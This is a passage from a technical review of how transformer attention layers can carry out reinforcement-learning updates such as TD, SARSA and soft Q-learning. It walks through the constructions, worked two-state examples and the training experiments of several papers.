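Here P does the work of the value matrix, Q combines the key and query matrices, and M is a mask that stops any token from reading the final one. In the construction, P is zero except for a 1 in its bottom-right corner, so tokens read and change only each other's last entries. Q has this form:

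| | First d columns | Next d columns | Last column |
|---|---|---|---|
| First d rows | −Cᵀ | Cᵀ | 0 |
| Next d rows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last row | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C can be any d × d matrix. Choosing C = αI, the step size times the identity matrix, gives ordinary TD, and other choices give a preconditioned version. With C = αI, the attention weight that token j gives to token i is

α φ(sᵢ)·(γφ(sⱼ′) − φ(sⱼ))

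The key holds the features of the state where a transition starts, and the query holds the discounted features of the next state minus those of the current one.

The proof follows the last entry of each token through the layers. Suppose that before some layer, the last entry of every transition token equals its TD error under the current w:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γw·φ(sᵢ′) − w·φ(sᵢ)

This is true at the start, where w is zero and the entry is just the reward. The layer then adds to token j the amount

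(α/n) Σᵢ δᵢ φ(sᵢ)·(γφ(sⱼ′) − φ(sⱼ)) = γΔw·φ(sⱼ′) − Δw·φ(sⱼ)

where

Δw = (α/n) Σᵢ δᵢ φ(sᵢ)

This Δw is the TD update for policy evaluation, averaged over the transitions in the prompt. The added amount turns the TD error under the old w into the TD error under the new w, so the next layer can repeat the operation. The final token has zeros in place of a next state, so each layer adds −Δw·φ(s) to that token's last entry. After L layers the entry is −w·φ(s), and flipping its sign gives the estimated value.

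TD ignores how its target depends on w, which corresponds to leaving the next state out of the attention layer's keys. The queries still include the next state because it is needed to update the TD errors.

As in the regression construction, w appears nowhere in the network, but a researcher could read the TD errors directly from the transition tokens.

The prompt's format also simplifies the computation. Each token pairs a state with its successor, and the successor's features are already multiplied by γ. A network that received states and rewards one after another would first have to assemble these pairs, and would need to have the discount factor built in or infer it.

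### A two-state example

Suppose state A always leads to B with a reward of 0, and B always leads back to A with a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.5 and the step size is 1. The prompt contains one transition of each kind. The features are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so w is a list of the two estimated values.

The true values satisfy V(A) = 0.5 V(B) and V(B) = 1 + 0.5 V(A), which gives V(A) = 2/3 and V(B) = 4/3.

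The last entries of the two transition tokens start as their rewards, 0 and 1. The final token's query for estimating the value of B is (0, −1), and its inner products with the keys of the two transitions are 0 and −1. The layer adds ½ × (0 × 0 + −1 × 1) = −0.5, so the estimate for B is 0.5. For A, the query is (−1, 0), and the only transition it matches has a last entry of 0, so the estimate stays at 0.

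The same layer also updates the transition tokens. The token for A → B has the query (−1, 0.5), because B is its next state. The inner product of this query with the key of the other transition is 0.5, so the layer adds ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 to the token's last entry. That entry is now the TD error at A, which the second layer can use.

| | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | True value |
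|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD error of A → B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.203 | 0 |
| TD error of B → A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.219 | 0 |
| Estimate for A | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.667 |
| Estimate for B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.906 | 1.333 |

The reward at B reaches A only at the second layer. With separate features for each state, information about rewards travels back one transition per layer, so a reward that arrives on the fourth step cannot affect a three-layer network's estimate. Even after the information arrives, the error in this example shrinks by only about a quarter per layer, so both estimates are still about 0.013 too low after 15 layers.

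A one-layer network is a special case. Starting from w = 0, the first TD step is

w = (α/n) Σᵢ rᵢ φ(sᵢ)

The first update contains no estimate for the next state because all estimates are still zero, so it is identical to the first gradient step of a regression that predicts immediate rewards. Wang and colleagues show that a single layer can therefore perform "one step of TD" with simpler weights that ignore the next state. The description is correct, but TD differs from regression in using the next state's estimated value, which such a network does not do, so evidence that a transformer has learned TD has to come from a network with at least two layers.

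### Other evaluation methods in the same architecture

Wang and colleagues also construct weights for three related algorithms. One is residual gradient, which differentiates the target as well as the prediction. It needs only a change to Q, which puts φ(sᵢ) − γφ(sᵢ′) into the keys. In the two-state example, its first step would give A an estimate of −0.25, where TD gives 0.

TD(λ) assigns each TD error to recently visited states as well as the current one, with less credit for earlier visits. This needs a different mask M, whose entries are multiplied by λ for each step back in time. Information about rewards can then cross several transitions in one layer. If λ is 0.5 and the agent went from A to B and back, the first layer already raises the estimate for A to 0.25.

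The last variant, average-reward TD, has no discount factor and measures each reward against the average so far. The network must track two quantities at once, so the construction uses two attention heads and an extra entry in each token as working memory.

To illustrate the basic construction, Wang and colleagues ran a 15-layer network on 300 random policy evaluation tasks with 5 to 10 states, five features per state and a discount factor of 0.9. The transition probabilities, rewards and policies varied across tasks, while the network's weights stayed the same. The average error fell as the prompt grew longer. Because they had set the weights by hand, this shows only that a transformer can evaluate policies this way, not that it would learn to do so in training.

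### The weights that training found

For the training experiment, Wang and colleagues generated tasks from Boyan's chain, a standard test problem in which an agent moves along a line of ten states. It moves forward one or two places from most states, but jumps to a random state from the last one. Each task had new transition probabilities, rewards and state features. Because each of the ten states had only four features, usually no w fits the true values exactly.

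The network had three layers of linear attention that shared the same P and Q, and each prompt contained 30 transitions. P and Q were both 9 × 9 matrices, so the researchers trained 162 numbers, fixing none of them at zero. They made 320 updates per task across 4,000 tasks.

They trained the network by TD as well, treating the whole transformer as a value function. At each update, they compared the output for the current state with the reward plus the discounted output for the next state, and changed P and Q to reduce the difference. This training favors accurate predictions but does not specify how the network should compute them.

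The learned matrices closely matched the construction. In P, the bottom-right entry grew and the others stayed near zero. In Q, the upper-left block approached −I and the block beside it approached I, while the remaining entries stayed near zero. The researchers averaged the matrices over 30 training runs after correcting for overall scale and sign, which can differ without changing anything the network computes except its step size.

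Training always produced the full TD weights with two, three or four layers, but with one layer it produced simpler weights that ignore the next state, as expected if a single step does not depend on that state. The architecture could also have performed residual gradient, but training did not produce that method. Wang and colleagues report the same overall conclusion for softmax attention, for layers with separate weights and for tasks based on CartPole, a simulated pole-balancing problem.

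TD did not emerge when the researchers kept the transition probabilities or the features the same in every task. A network trained on such tasks can store facts about the environment in its weights, so it has less need to infer them from the prompt. This is relevant to trained agents and language models because their training may contain many near-repetitions of the same environments.

The match between the weights is strong evidence that TD emerged from training in this network. But as in the regression experiments, the architecture allows few alternatives, and here the prompt also gives each transition in the form TD requires.

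### What the theory says about training

Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on an invariant set, a set of weights that training cannot leave once it has entered. Their theorem concerns a single layer and the average training update, not the noisy updates of an actual run. It also assumes that the features are independent of the task's dynamics and that reordering the features or flipping their signs does not change their distribution.

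Under these assumptions, the following weights form an invariant set. P has a single non-zero entry, η, in its bottom-right corner. The first d columns of Q contain cI in the top block and c′I in the block below, and the rest of Q is zero. When c′ is zero, the layer performs one step of TD from w = 0.

The theorem does not prove that training ever enters this set, or that training within the set moves towards c′ = 0. The set is quite broad. Taking η = 1, c = −1 and c′ = 1 gives one step of residual gradient, and taking c = c′ = 0 gives a network that outputs zero for every prompt. The theorem is compatible with TD emerging, but it does not explain why training would produce TD rather than these alternatives. Because it covers only one layer, it also does not apply to the deeper networks in which the estimate for the next state matters.

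The 2025 paper *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* takes a different approach and asks whether the TD weights minimise a training loss. It analyses deep networks that repeat the same layer, and it changes the prompt. Instead of sampled transitions, the prompt lists every state exactly once, with its reward and the probability-weighted average of its next-state features. Each state has its own feature, and the layer no longer divides by n. With a step size of 1, each layer then computes

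V(s) ← r(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and P(s′|s) is the probability of reaching s′ from s. This is a standard method for computing values when the environment is fully known. Each layer multiplies the largest possible error by γ, so the estimates converge to the true values as depth grows. In the two-state example, the estimates for A and B would be (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1.25) after one, two and three layers, considerably faster than before.

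The loss in the paper is the norm of the expected update (NEU):

J(θ) = ‖E[(r + γ·output for s′ − output for s) × ∇θ(output for s)]‖

where θ stands for the transformer's weights. J measures how far the average training update would move the weights, and it cannot be negative. The theorem states that J approaches zero for the TD weights as the number of layers goes to infinity. The proof bounds the two factors separately. The expected TD error of the output is at most proportional to γᴸ for L layers, and the gradient grows no faster than L². Since γᴸ shrinks faster than L² grows, the product vanishes.

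A global minimiser of J does not necessarily predict well, because J = 0 for any weights that the average update would leave unchanged. The TD weights do predict well in this setting, because their estimates converge to the true values and no other weights could do better. But another algorithm that computed the true values would do equally well, so the theorem does not distinguish TD from such an algorithm. The theorem also fixes many weights at zero, holds exactly only in the limit of infinite depth, and does not establish whether training reaches the minimum.

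The paper's experiments are more informative about whether training produces the TD weights. They used two methods to train 30-layer looped networks on 20,000 tasks. One was TD, as before. The other was Monte Carlo training, which compares the network's output with the actual discounted sum of rewards over the next 200 steps, without estimating the next state's value. Averaged over 20 runs, both methods produced the TD weights, and the small deviations from them also looked alike. The trained networks also worked on ordinary sampled transitions, where their error fell as prompts got longer.

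The Monte Carlo result rules out the idea that the network just copies the algorithm that trained it. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* takes it as evidence that the model itself determines how best to learn from its context. But the prompt is a list of states and transition probabilities, with no trajectory along which to add up rewards, so the network could not have applied a Monte Carlo method to it even if that had been the better choice. A more demanding test would train on prompts that allow both methods.

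### Softmax attention

All the proofs so far use linear attention. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, extend the construction to softmax. Their network does not fit a shared w at all. It keeps an estimate v(s) for every state in the prompt and updates each one by a weighted average of TD errors:

v(s) ← v(s) + Σₖ K(sₖ, s) δₖ

with δₖ = rₖ + γv(sₖ′) − v(sₖ) and

K(sₖ, s) = exp(x(s)·x(sₖ)) / Σₘ exp(x(s)·x(sₘ))

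Here x(s) is the feature vector of state s. The kernel K measures similarity between states and is exactly the softmax attention weight. If a transition turns out better than expected, the value estimate rises for the state where it began and, to a lesser extent, for states with similar features. Xie and colleagues call this weighted softmax TD.

Softmax's positive weights matter less here than in regression, where they kept each prediction between the smallest and largest labels. Each layer's change to a value estimate must still lie between the smallest and largest TD errors, but TD errors can be negative, and the changes add up over layers. The estimate for B in the two-state example can therefore rise to 1.33 even though no reward exceeds 1.

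Each token holds the state's features, the reward and two memory entries, one for v(sₖ) and one for γv(sₖ′). Both memory entries start at zero, and two attention heads keep them up to date:

- The current-value head computes the TD error of each transition as reward plus the second memory entry minus the first. It then averages these errors with the softmax weights and adds the result to v(sₖ).
- The target-value head computes the same averages, moves each one back by one token and multiplies it by γ. This updates γv(sₖ′), because the next state of one transition is the starting state of the following one.

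The shift by one token is a fixed operation that the researchers add after the attention step. Xie and colleagues show that one softmax head followed by such a shift gives the same result as the two heads. Each token contains only one state's features, so the prompt provides less than it does in the linear construction. The designers instead build the link between successive states and the discount factor into the architecture. The layer is not a standard transformer layer, although its attention is standard softmax.

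The two constructions also differ in what their tokens store. With linear attention, every transition token stores its TD error, and only the final token stores a value. With softmax attention, every token stores values, and the TD errors exist only briefly, in the value vectors of the attention heads. A researcher who looked for stored TD errors could therefore miss the softmax version.

Xie and colleagues tested a 15-layer network with hand-set weights on 300 random tasks, the same way as in the earlier demonstration with linear attention. The network used the same weights for every task, and its error fell as the prompt grew longer. As before, this shows what softmax attention can compute.

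#### Evidence from training

The training experiment used three layers with shared weights, on versions of Boyan's chain with 64 states. During training, attention became increasingly concentrated on each token's own state. The learned weights developed the right signs only after this concentration reached a moderate level. These signs were positive for the reward and the next state's value, and negative for the current value.

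This is weaker evidence than the earlier experiment with linear attention. The researchers fixed some weights at zero so that the network could not overwrite features or rewards. The matrices they display are averages over five runs, each taken when the weights most resembled the construction. A separate test with fewer weights fixed at zero gave similar results, but there the researchers also pushed attention towards each token's own position to speed up training.

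Xie and colleagues also prove that the constructed weights minimise the NEU loss in the limit where first the prompt and then the network becomes infinitely large. The bound for finite sizes contains the term L(2 + γ)²ᴸ/n. For 15 layers and a discount factor of 0.9, the numerator is about 10¹⁵, so the bound is almost uninformative for a 15-layer network with a prompt of realistic length.

### The convergence condition and table lookup

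The softmax network does not converge to the true values for all features. The proof by Xie and colleagues assumes that, for each state, the transitions in the prompt that start from that state receive more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention in total. This threshold is 95 per cent when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and 99.5 per cent when it is 0.99.

The number comes from adding up the ways in which errors can persist. Let m be the share of attention that a state gives to itself, and suppose that no current estimate is off by more than E. After one layer, a fraction 1 − m of the state's own error remains. The errors of other states contribute up to (1 − m)E, because the state averages in their TD errors as well. The estimates for next states contribute up to γE. The new error is therefore at most

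(2(1 − m) + γ)E

which is smaller than E only if m is greater than (1 + γ)/2.

This calculation assumes that all the errors push in the same direction, which they need not do. The condition is sufficient for convergence, and the two-state example shows that it is not necessary. There the condition requires a share of more than 75 per cent, but the estimates converge for any share above 50 per cent. The table gives the estimates for A and B under three versions of the update:

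| Estimates for (A, B) | Linear attention | Softmax, 60% on own state | Softmax, 100% on own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| After layer 2 | (0.125, 0.75) | (0.58, 0.92) | (0.5, 1) |
| After layer 3 | (0.25, 0.906) | (0.656, 1.094) | (0.5, 1.25) |
| True values | (0.667, 1.333) | (0.667, 1.333) | (0.667, 1.333) |

With 60 per cent self-attention, A gets an estimate of 0.4 in the first layer, before information about the reward could have passed back along the transition from A to B. The 0.4 comes from treating A and B as similar states. This happens to help here because both values are positive, but the estimate would be just as large if A led somewhere else.

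The condition is hard to meet with ordinary features. Suppose there are ten equally frequent states, and each has its own feature with a value of 1. A state then gives only 23 per cent of its attention to itself. To get above 95 per cent, the network would have to multiply the inner products by more than 5. Scaling does not always help. If one state's features are exactly half of another's, its inner product with the other state is larger than with itself, so it will attend mostly to the other state at any scale.

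Even where the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only slow convergence. At a discount factor of 0.9, its bound on the error shrinks by less than 5 per cent per layer, so the bound is still 46 per cent of the initial error after 15 layers and takes about 90 layers to reach 1 per cent. Actual convergence can be faster, and in the 2026 paper on chain of thought the transformer performs one update per generated token, so its depth does not limit the number of updates. The theorem also allows a further error that shrinks as the prompt grows, and it assumes that the prompt visits every state. The training experiment did not meet this assumption, because its prompts had ten transitions, too few to visit all 64 states in its chains.

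If a state gives all its attention to itself, the update simplifies to

v(s) ← average of r + γv(s′) over the visits to s

This is tabular value estimation, in which the learner keeps a separate value estimate for each state and shares no information between them. When 95 per cent of a state's attention weight is on itself, at most 5 per cent of the weight in each update comes from elsewhere. The convergence proof therefore covers a network that works very much like a lookup table and makes little use of the kernel's main advantage, its ability to generalise from one state to another.

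The network starts with zeros in this table and computes the values from the rewards and transitions in the prompt, so it would give different values for the same states in a new environment. It performs full TD learning, including the estimate for the next state, but it has no compact set of parameters that ties the states together. By contrast, with linear attention and overlapping features, a reward in one state changes w and therefore the estimates for many others, including states that don't appear in the prompt.

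The two versions would estimate different values for such a state. In a trained network that has converged on the two-state example, linear attention would give a new state with twice the features of B a value of 2.67, twice that of B, because the estimate is linear in the features. Softmax attention that concentrated on B would give the new state about 1.33, the same value as B.

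## How attention updates Q-function parameters and compares actions

In the constructions for policy evaluation, w appears nowhere in the network, and no layer compares actions. Two papers from 2026 change this. They put w into the prompt as its own token, and attention adds the update to that token, so the forward pass outputs new Q-function parameters. Attention can therefore provably update a Q-function's parameters, but the proofs depend heavily on what else the prompt contains.

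### Why control is harder than evaluation

Suppose the discount factor is 0.5, and a transition earns no reward and leads to a state with two actions, whose estimated values are 1.0 and 0.5. Policy evaluation uses the value of the action the policy takes next, so if the agent took the second action, the target is 0.25. Q-learning uses the value of the better action, whether or not the agent took it, so its target is 0.5. Q-learning can therefore learn a good policy from data collected by a bad one, which researchers call off-policy learning.

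The maximum makes this hard for attention. It ranges over all the actions the agent could have taken, but a record of experience contains only the actions the agent took, so the prompt has to describe the others as well. Linear attention also cannot compute a maximum exactly, because its outputs are sums of products of the numbers in the prompt, so they change smoothly with those numbers, while the maximum of two values has a kink where they are equal.

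### Policy improvement without a maximum

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, avoid the maximum by using SARSA, an algorithm named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Its TD error is

δ = r + γw·φ(s′,a′) − w·φ(s,a)

where a′ is the action the agent actually took in the next state. Each transition token holds φ(s,a), γφ(s′,a′) and r, and the last token holds the number 1 followed by w.

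A single layer of linear attention performs the update. The query of the last token turns its contents into the list (−w, w, 1). The inner product of this list with transition token i is −w·φ(s,a) + γw·φ(s′,a′) + r, which is the TD error δᵢ. The value vector of that token is αφ(sᵢ,aᵢ). After averaging over the n transitions, the layer adds

Δw = (α/n) Σᵢ δᵢ φ(sᵢ,aᵢ)

to the w in the last token. In the linear construction for policy evaluation, the value vectors held the TD errors, whereas here the attention weights are the TD errors.

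The policy improves because of a loop outside the transformer. A program takes the new w, compares actions by w·φ(s,a), and usually picks the one with the highest value, but occasionally a random one. It collects the next 20 transitions this way and writes them into a fresh prompt together with w. The transformer only evaluates the policy that produced the latest transitions.

Liang and Lai give a similar construction for actor-critic methods, which keep separate parameters for a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic). The actor picks action a with probability proportional to exp(λ·φ_π(s,a)), where φ_π is a second set of features. If the TD error is positive, the update moves λ in the direction

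g = φ_π(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) φ_π(s,b)

and makes the action more likely. The second term averages over every action available in the state, so g compares the chosen action with the alternatives. The transformer does not calculate g, because the prompt already contains it.

To test how much this help mattered, Liang and Lai replaced g with the plain features of the chosen action and trained the network again. With the original prompt, the trained transformer's average return on new tasks was 0.39, the same as the actor-critic algorithm's. With the plainer prompt, it stayed at about 0.31, even after three times as much training. The network still updated the critic exactly, but it could not compute g because the prompt no longer described the other actions.

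### Training a network to copy the algorithm

Both 2026 papers use teacher-mimicking training. For each prompt, the researchers run one step of the known algorithm, which serves as the teacher, and train the transformer to output the same new w. The loss is

½ ‖w from the transformer − w from the teacher‖²

It compares only the outputs and does not say what the attention matrices should be.

Liang and Lai trained their one-layer network on 5,000 random environments with nine states and four actions. They initialized the weights that the construction needs to small random values and the others to zero. The trained matrices matched the construction almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 1.000. This measure ignores overall scale, which the construction leaves free. On 100 new environments, the frozen network's average return was 0.41, compared with 0.42 for SARSA.

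The network also worked on a task unlike any in its training, a 3 × 3 grid with a cliff in the middle. Its final policy reached the goal in 4.56 steps on average, the same as SARSA. The best possible policy takes 4.50 steps, and random moves take about 53. The network had trained with a discount factor of 0.5 but could handle a value of 1 here because the discount factor is included in the prompt. A network that had memorised good actions for familiar environments would have failed on this task, so this is good evidence that the weights contain a general update rule.

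Liang and Lai also prove that training converges to the construction if the weights start close enough to it and the training tasks are varied enough. The theorem does not cover the distant random starting points they used in practice.

#### When imitation fails

It would be easy to dismiss these results on the grounds that a network trained to copy SARSA will obviously learn SARSA. But the copying can fail. Liang and Lai repeated the experiment with other kinds of attention and kept everything else the same:

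| Attention | Average return, one head | Average return, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.404 | – |
| ReLU | 0.219 | 0.402 |
| Softmax | 0.110 | 0.136 |
| SARSA itself | 0.403 | |

For this update, the attention weights have to equal TD errors, which are often negative. ReLU attention replaces negative weights with zero, so one head can represent only the positive errors, but a second head can supply the negative ones. Softmax weights cannot be negative either, and because their sum is fixed, they cannot all grow when the errors do. Softmax attention did not learn the update even when the right answer was its training target.

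In teacher-mimicking training, the researchers chose the algorithm and trained the network to reproduce it. The experiment therefore tests whether gradient descent can find a known solution when the loss rewards exactly that solution. In the earlier TD experiments by Wang and colleagues, the loss did not specify an algorithm. Neither of the two 2026 papers trains a network to earn reward and then finds SARSA or Q-learning inside it, so the evidence that these algorithms emerge on their own is weaker for control than for evaluation.

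Liang and Lai overstate their results when they conclude that transformers naturally favour reinforcement learning algorithms. They designed the prompt, set the irrelevant weights to zero and supplied the algorithm's answers, and the standard form of attention failed their test.

### A softmax layer that compares actions

Mo, Zhao and Kong (2026), in *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, bring the comparison of actions into the network. They combine the two kinds of attention, using softmax to choose among actions and linear attention to update w. Their prompt has three types of token:

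| Token | How many | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Transition | One per transition | φ(s,a), the reward and a copy of w |
| Candidate action | One per transition and possible next action | φ(s′,a′) for that action |
| Parameter token | One | The number 1 and w |

With 20 transitions and four actions, this makes 20 + 80 + 1 = 101 tokens.

In the first layer, each transition token attends to its own candidate actions and to nothing else. The score of candidate a′ is w·φ(s′,a′)/τ, which is its estimated value divided by a number τ called the temperature. The softmax turns these scores into the weights

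π(a′) = exp(w·φ(s′,a′)/τ) / Σ_b exp(w·φ(s′,b)/τ)

The layer uses these weights to average the candidates' features and stores the average, φ̄, in an empty part of the transition token. Since the Q-function is linear in the features, w·φ̄ is the weighted average of the next actions' values, which is the soft maximum. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the best action, and the soft maximum approaches the ordinary, or hard, maximum.

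The second layer works much like the SARSA layer. The parameter token gives transition i an attention weight of

δᵢ = rᵢ + γw·φ̄ᵢ − w·φ(sᵢ,aᵢ)

and the layer adds (α/n) Σᵢ δᵢ φ(sᵢ,aᵢ) to w. The network thus performs one step of soft Q-learning exactly, and one step of ordinary Q-learning approximately.

#### One update, step by step

The transition from the beginning of this section has no reward and next-action values of 1.0 and 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. Suppose the current estimate for the action taken, the step size and the temperature are all 0.2. If each of the three state–action pairs has its own feature, then w = (0.2, 1.0, 0.5).

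1. The transition token scores the two candidates 1.0/0.2 = 5 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.
2. The softmax gives them weights of about 0.924 and 0.076, so the averaged feature vector is (0, 0.924, 0.076).
3. In the second layer, the inner product of w with this vector is 0.962, the soft maximum.
4. The TD error is 0 + 0.5 × 0.962 − 0.2 = 0.281.
5. The layer adds 0.2 × 0.281 = 0.056 to the first entry of w, which rises from 0.2 to 0.256.

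With the hard maximum, the estimate would have risen by 0.060. SARSA would have raised it by 0.060 if the agent had taken the better action next, but by only 0.010 if it had taken the worse one. The temperature determines how close the network comes to Q-learning:

| Temperature | Weight on the better action | Soft maximum | Increase in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.811 | 0.041 |
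| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.866 | 0.047 |
| 0.2 | 0.924 | 0.962 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.060 |
| Hard maximum | 1 | 1 | 0.060 |

At a very high temperature, all actions get equal weight, so the network evaluates a random policy. Lowering the temperature moves the network toward Q-learning.

#### How far the soft maximum can be off

Mo and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between their update and exact Q-learning. If every next state has a single best action, then

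‖w from Q-learning − w from the transformer‖ ≤ 2αγ B_q B_φ (m − 1) e^(−Δ/τ)

Here m is the number of actions, B_q and B_φ are the largest possible sizes of a Q-value and a feature vector, and Δ is the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any next state. In the worked example, the gap is 0.5 and the bound is 0.2 × e^(−2.5), or about 0.016. The actual difference is 0.004.

When two actions have nearly equal values, e^(−Δ/τ) is close to 1 and the bound is weak, but confusing the actions does little harm. With two actions, the soft maximum falls short of the hard one by Δ/(1 + e^(Δ/τ)), which is at most about 0.28τ for any gap Δ, or 0.056 at a temperature of 0.2.

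Other constructions use many more attention heads to compare actions. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) uses separate heads to read out the estimated value of every action at every step. One part of its network needs 5HA heads for episodes of H steps with A actions, or 400 heads for 20 steps and four actions. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) also gives each action its own pair of heads, which copy the action's value in the next state into a separate entry for a layer that processes each token separately. The softmax construction needs one head per layer because the softmax compares the actions.

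### What training recovered

Mo and colleagues trained the two-layer network to copy soft Q-learning. The environments had nine states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.5, and each prompt contained 20 transitions. They repeated the training with five random seeds. Each run used 46.4 million tasks, and every task had a new environment, new features and a new starting w.

They allowed 16 blocks of the attention matrices to train and set everything else to zero. They prove that weights outside these blocks stay at zero if they start there, so the network is not under pressure to use them. Six of the blocks are enough to perform the update, and the network fails if any one of them is missing and only the other five are available:

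| Block | What it does | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Scores the candidate actions | All actions get equal weight |
| L | Writes the averaged features into the transition token | The next state has no effect |
| B₊ | Adds the discounted value of the next state | The next state has no effect |
| B₋ | Subtracts the current estimate | The update no longer corrects for what w already predicts |
| B_r | Adds the reward | Rewards have no effect |
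| C | Writes the update into w | w never changes |

The trained matrices had the structure the theory predicts. Block A should equal the identity matrix divided by the temperature, so at a temperature of 0.2 its diagonal entries should be 5. They averaged 4.95. On new prompts, the trained network's update differed from its teacher's by 0.013 per cent and from exact Q-learning by 0.64 per cent. In 99.99 per cent of transitions, the action with the highest estimated value received the most attention.

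That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. Any positive multiple of the identity matrix in block A ranks the actions correctly, whatever the temperature. The numbers during training show the difference:

| Training tasks | Average diagonal entry of A (target 5) | Agreement on the best action | Difference from the teacher's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 million | 1.35 | 95.3% | 9.0% |
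| 10.24 million | 3.48 | 98.2% | 4.5% |
| 20.48 million | 4.59 | 99.92% | 0.066% |
| 46.4 million | 4.95 | 99.99% | 0.013% |

After less than 1 per cent of training, agreement on the best action had already reached 95 per cent, though the network's attention was still much too evenly spread. The values in block A and the size of the updates are better evidence than this agreement that the network learned soft Q-learning.

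The temperature also matters when the features change. Mo and colleagues tested the same network on prompts with a separate feature for each state–action pair, and its updates differed from exact Q-learning by 4.8 per cent. It still matched its teacher to within 0.08 per cent, so most of the difference comes from the soft maximum. The Q-values had a wider range in training, which probably made the gaps between actions larger relative to the temperature.

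#### Performance on new tasks

The researchers then let the frozen network control an agent in 512 new environments. After 20,000 steps, or 1,000 updates of w, the average returns were as follows:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Best possible policy | 0.529 |
| Q-learning after every step, with a shrinking step size | 0.523 |
| Soft Q-learning, the teacher | 0.480 |
| Trained transformer | 0.479 |
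| Q-learning on the same 20-step windows | 0.465 |
| Random actions | −0.002 |

The transformer did as well as the teacher it was trained on, but it also picked up the teacher's shortcomings. Ordinary Q-learning that updates after every environment step and uses a smaller step size for state-action pairs it has visited often came much closer to the optimum. The transformer's step size is fixed in its weights, as is its discount factor, which this construction does not include in the prompt.

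A closer approximation to the hard maximum did not produce better policies either. In a separate experiment with only the six essential blocks, the transformer's average return was 0.504 at a temperature of 1 and 0.483 at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.474 for windowed Q-learning with the hard maximum. Each transformer average has a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.02, roughly as large as the difference between them. The closer approximation may not have helped because a hard maximum over noisy estimates tends to pick those that are too high, while averaging reduces this effect.

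#### Why low temperatures are expensive

Training gets harder as the temperature τ falls. For the six-block network, Mo and colleagues prove that the number of gradient steps needed to reduce the distance to an exact solution by a given factor grows as τ⁻⁵ in the worst case, so halving the temperature can require 32 times as many steps. This result holds only near a solution, at low temperatures, and for idealised training that averages over all possible tasks.

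A rough calculation explains the exponent. The overall scale of block A affects the update only when two actions are nearly tied, since otherwise the softmax puts almost all the weight on one of them. These near-ties make up a share of transitions proportional to τ. In a near-tie, a small error in the scale changes the soft maximum by an amount proportional to τ², and so changes the squared loss by an amount proportional to τ⁴. Averaged over all transitions, the effect on the loss is proportional to τ⁵, which means that at low temperatures the loss contains very little information about the correct scale.

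The experiments fit this account. With 20.48 million tasks, the six-block network learned a scale of 4.99 at a temperature of 0.2, where the target was 5, but only 8.17 at a temperature of 0.1, where the target was 10. Its updates at the lower temperature still differed from the teacher's by less than 0.1 per cent. The exact scale is hard to learn because changing it barely affects the updates.

### What the network did not have to do

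Much of the work in these experiments happens before the prompt reaches the network. For the Q-learning construction, the researchers supplied:

- the current w, both in its own token and in every transition token
- the features of all possible next actions, including those the agent never took
- an attention mask that tells each transition which candidates belong to it
- zeros in the parts of the weight matrices that the update does not need
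- the result of a soft Q-learning step as the training target

A network that read an ordinary record of states, actions and rewards would itself have to set initial Q-function parameters w, identify the available actions and link each one to the right transition. The experiments do not test whether a network could learn to do any of this through training.

The network also performs only one update per forward pass. In the four-transition example from the first section, suppose w starts at zero, with the same discount factor of 0.9 and step size of 0.5. The first pass raises the estimate for going right in B to 0.125, because the update averages over the four transitions, and leaves the two actions in A tied. An outside program has to replace every copy of the old w with the new one before the second pass. At a temperature of 0.2, the second pass raises the estimate for going left in A to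 about 0.009, which breaks the tie. Another program still has to read w and choose left.

A second copy of the two layers, stacked on the first, would compare actions by outdated values, because the transition tokens still hold the old w after the first update. The SARSA construction avoids this problem because its transition tokens contain no w. If its unused weights are zero, identical layers can apply several updates to the same transitions.

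*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that performs tabular Q-learning without the outside program. The transformer carries the updated values forward in continuous thought tokens, which are vectors that it generates and adds to its context instead of words. The same weights work for sequences of any length, and the actions can come from any policy. However, the proof assumes hard attention, in which each token attends only to its best match, and the vectors must grow with the number of states and actions.

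The outside loop also changes what "in context" learning means. In the evaluation networks, a longer prompt gave the transformer more experience to learn from. Here each prompt contains only the latest 20 transitions, and everything the agent learned earlier is stored only in w. The transformer resembles a learned update rule that a program calls repeatedly. A language model that improves as it reads a long history would have to keep something like w in its own hidden vectors.

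The results are strong evidence that a softmax layer and a linear layer can together perform an off-policy control update, including the comparison between actions, with a precise bound on the error. They also show that gradient descent can find weights that do this when the loss is designed to produce them. They provide little evidence about ordinary pretraining, where a model predicts text or actions and receives no updated parameters to copy. Language models also use softmax attention throughout, and softmax attention alone failed to learn even the simpler SARSA update. The other layers in a language model might make up for this, but neither training experiment included them.

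### Local Q-functions from retrieved transitions

Researchers can also build the algorithm in rather than rely on training to discover it. *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this for offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed set of recorded transitions and cannot try new actions. Most methods fit one Q-function to the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues argue that this works badly when a task has distinct parts. For instance, what a simulated walking robot learns about speeding up may not help it recover from an unusual position.

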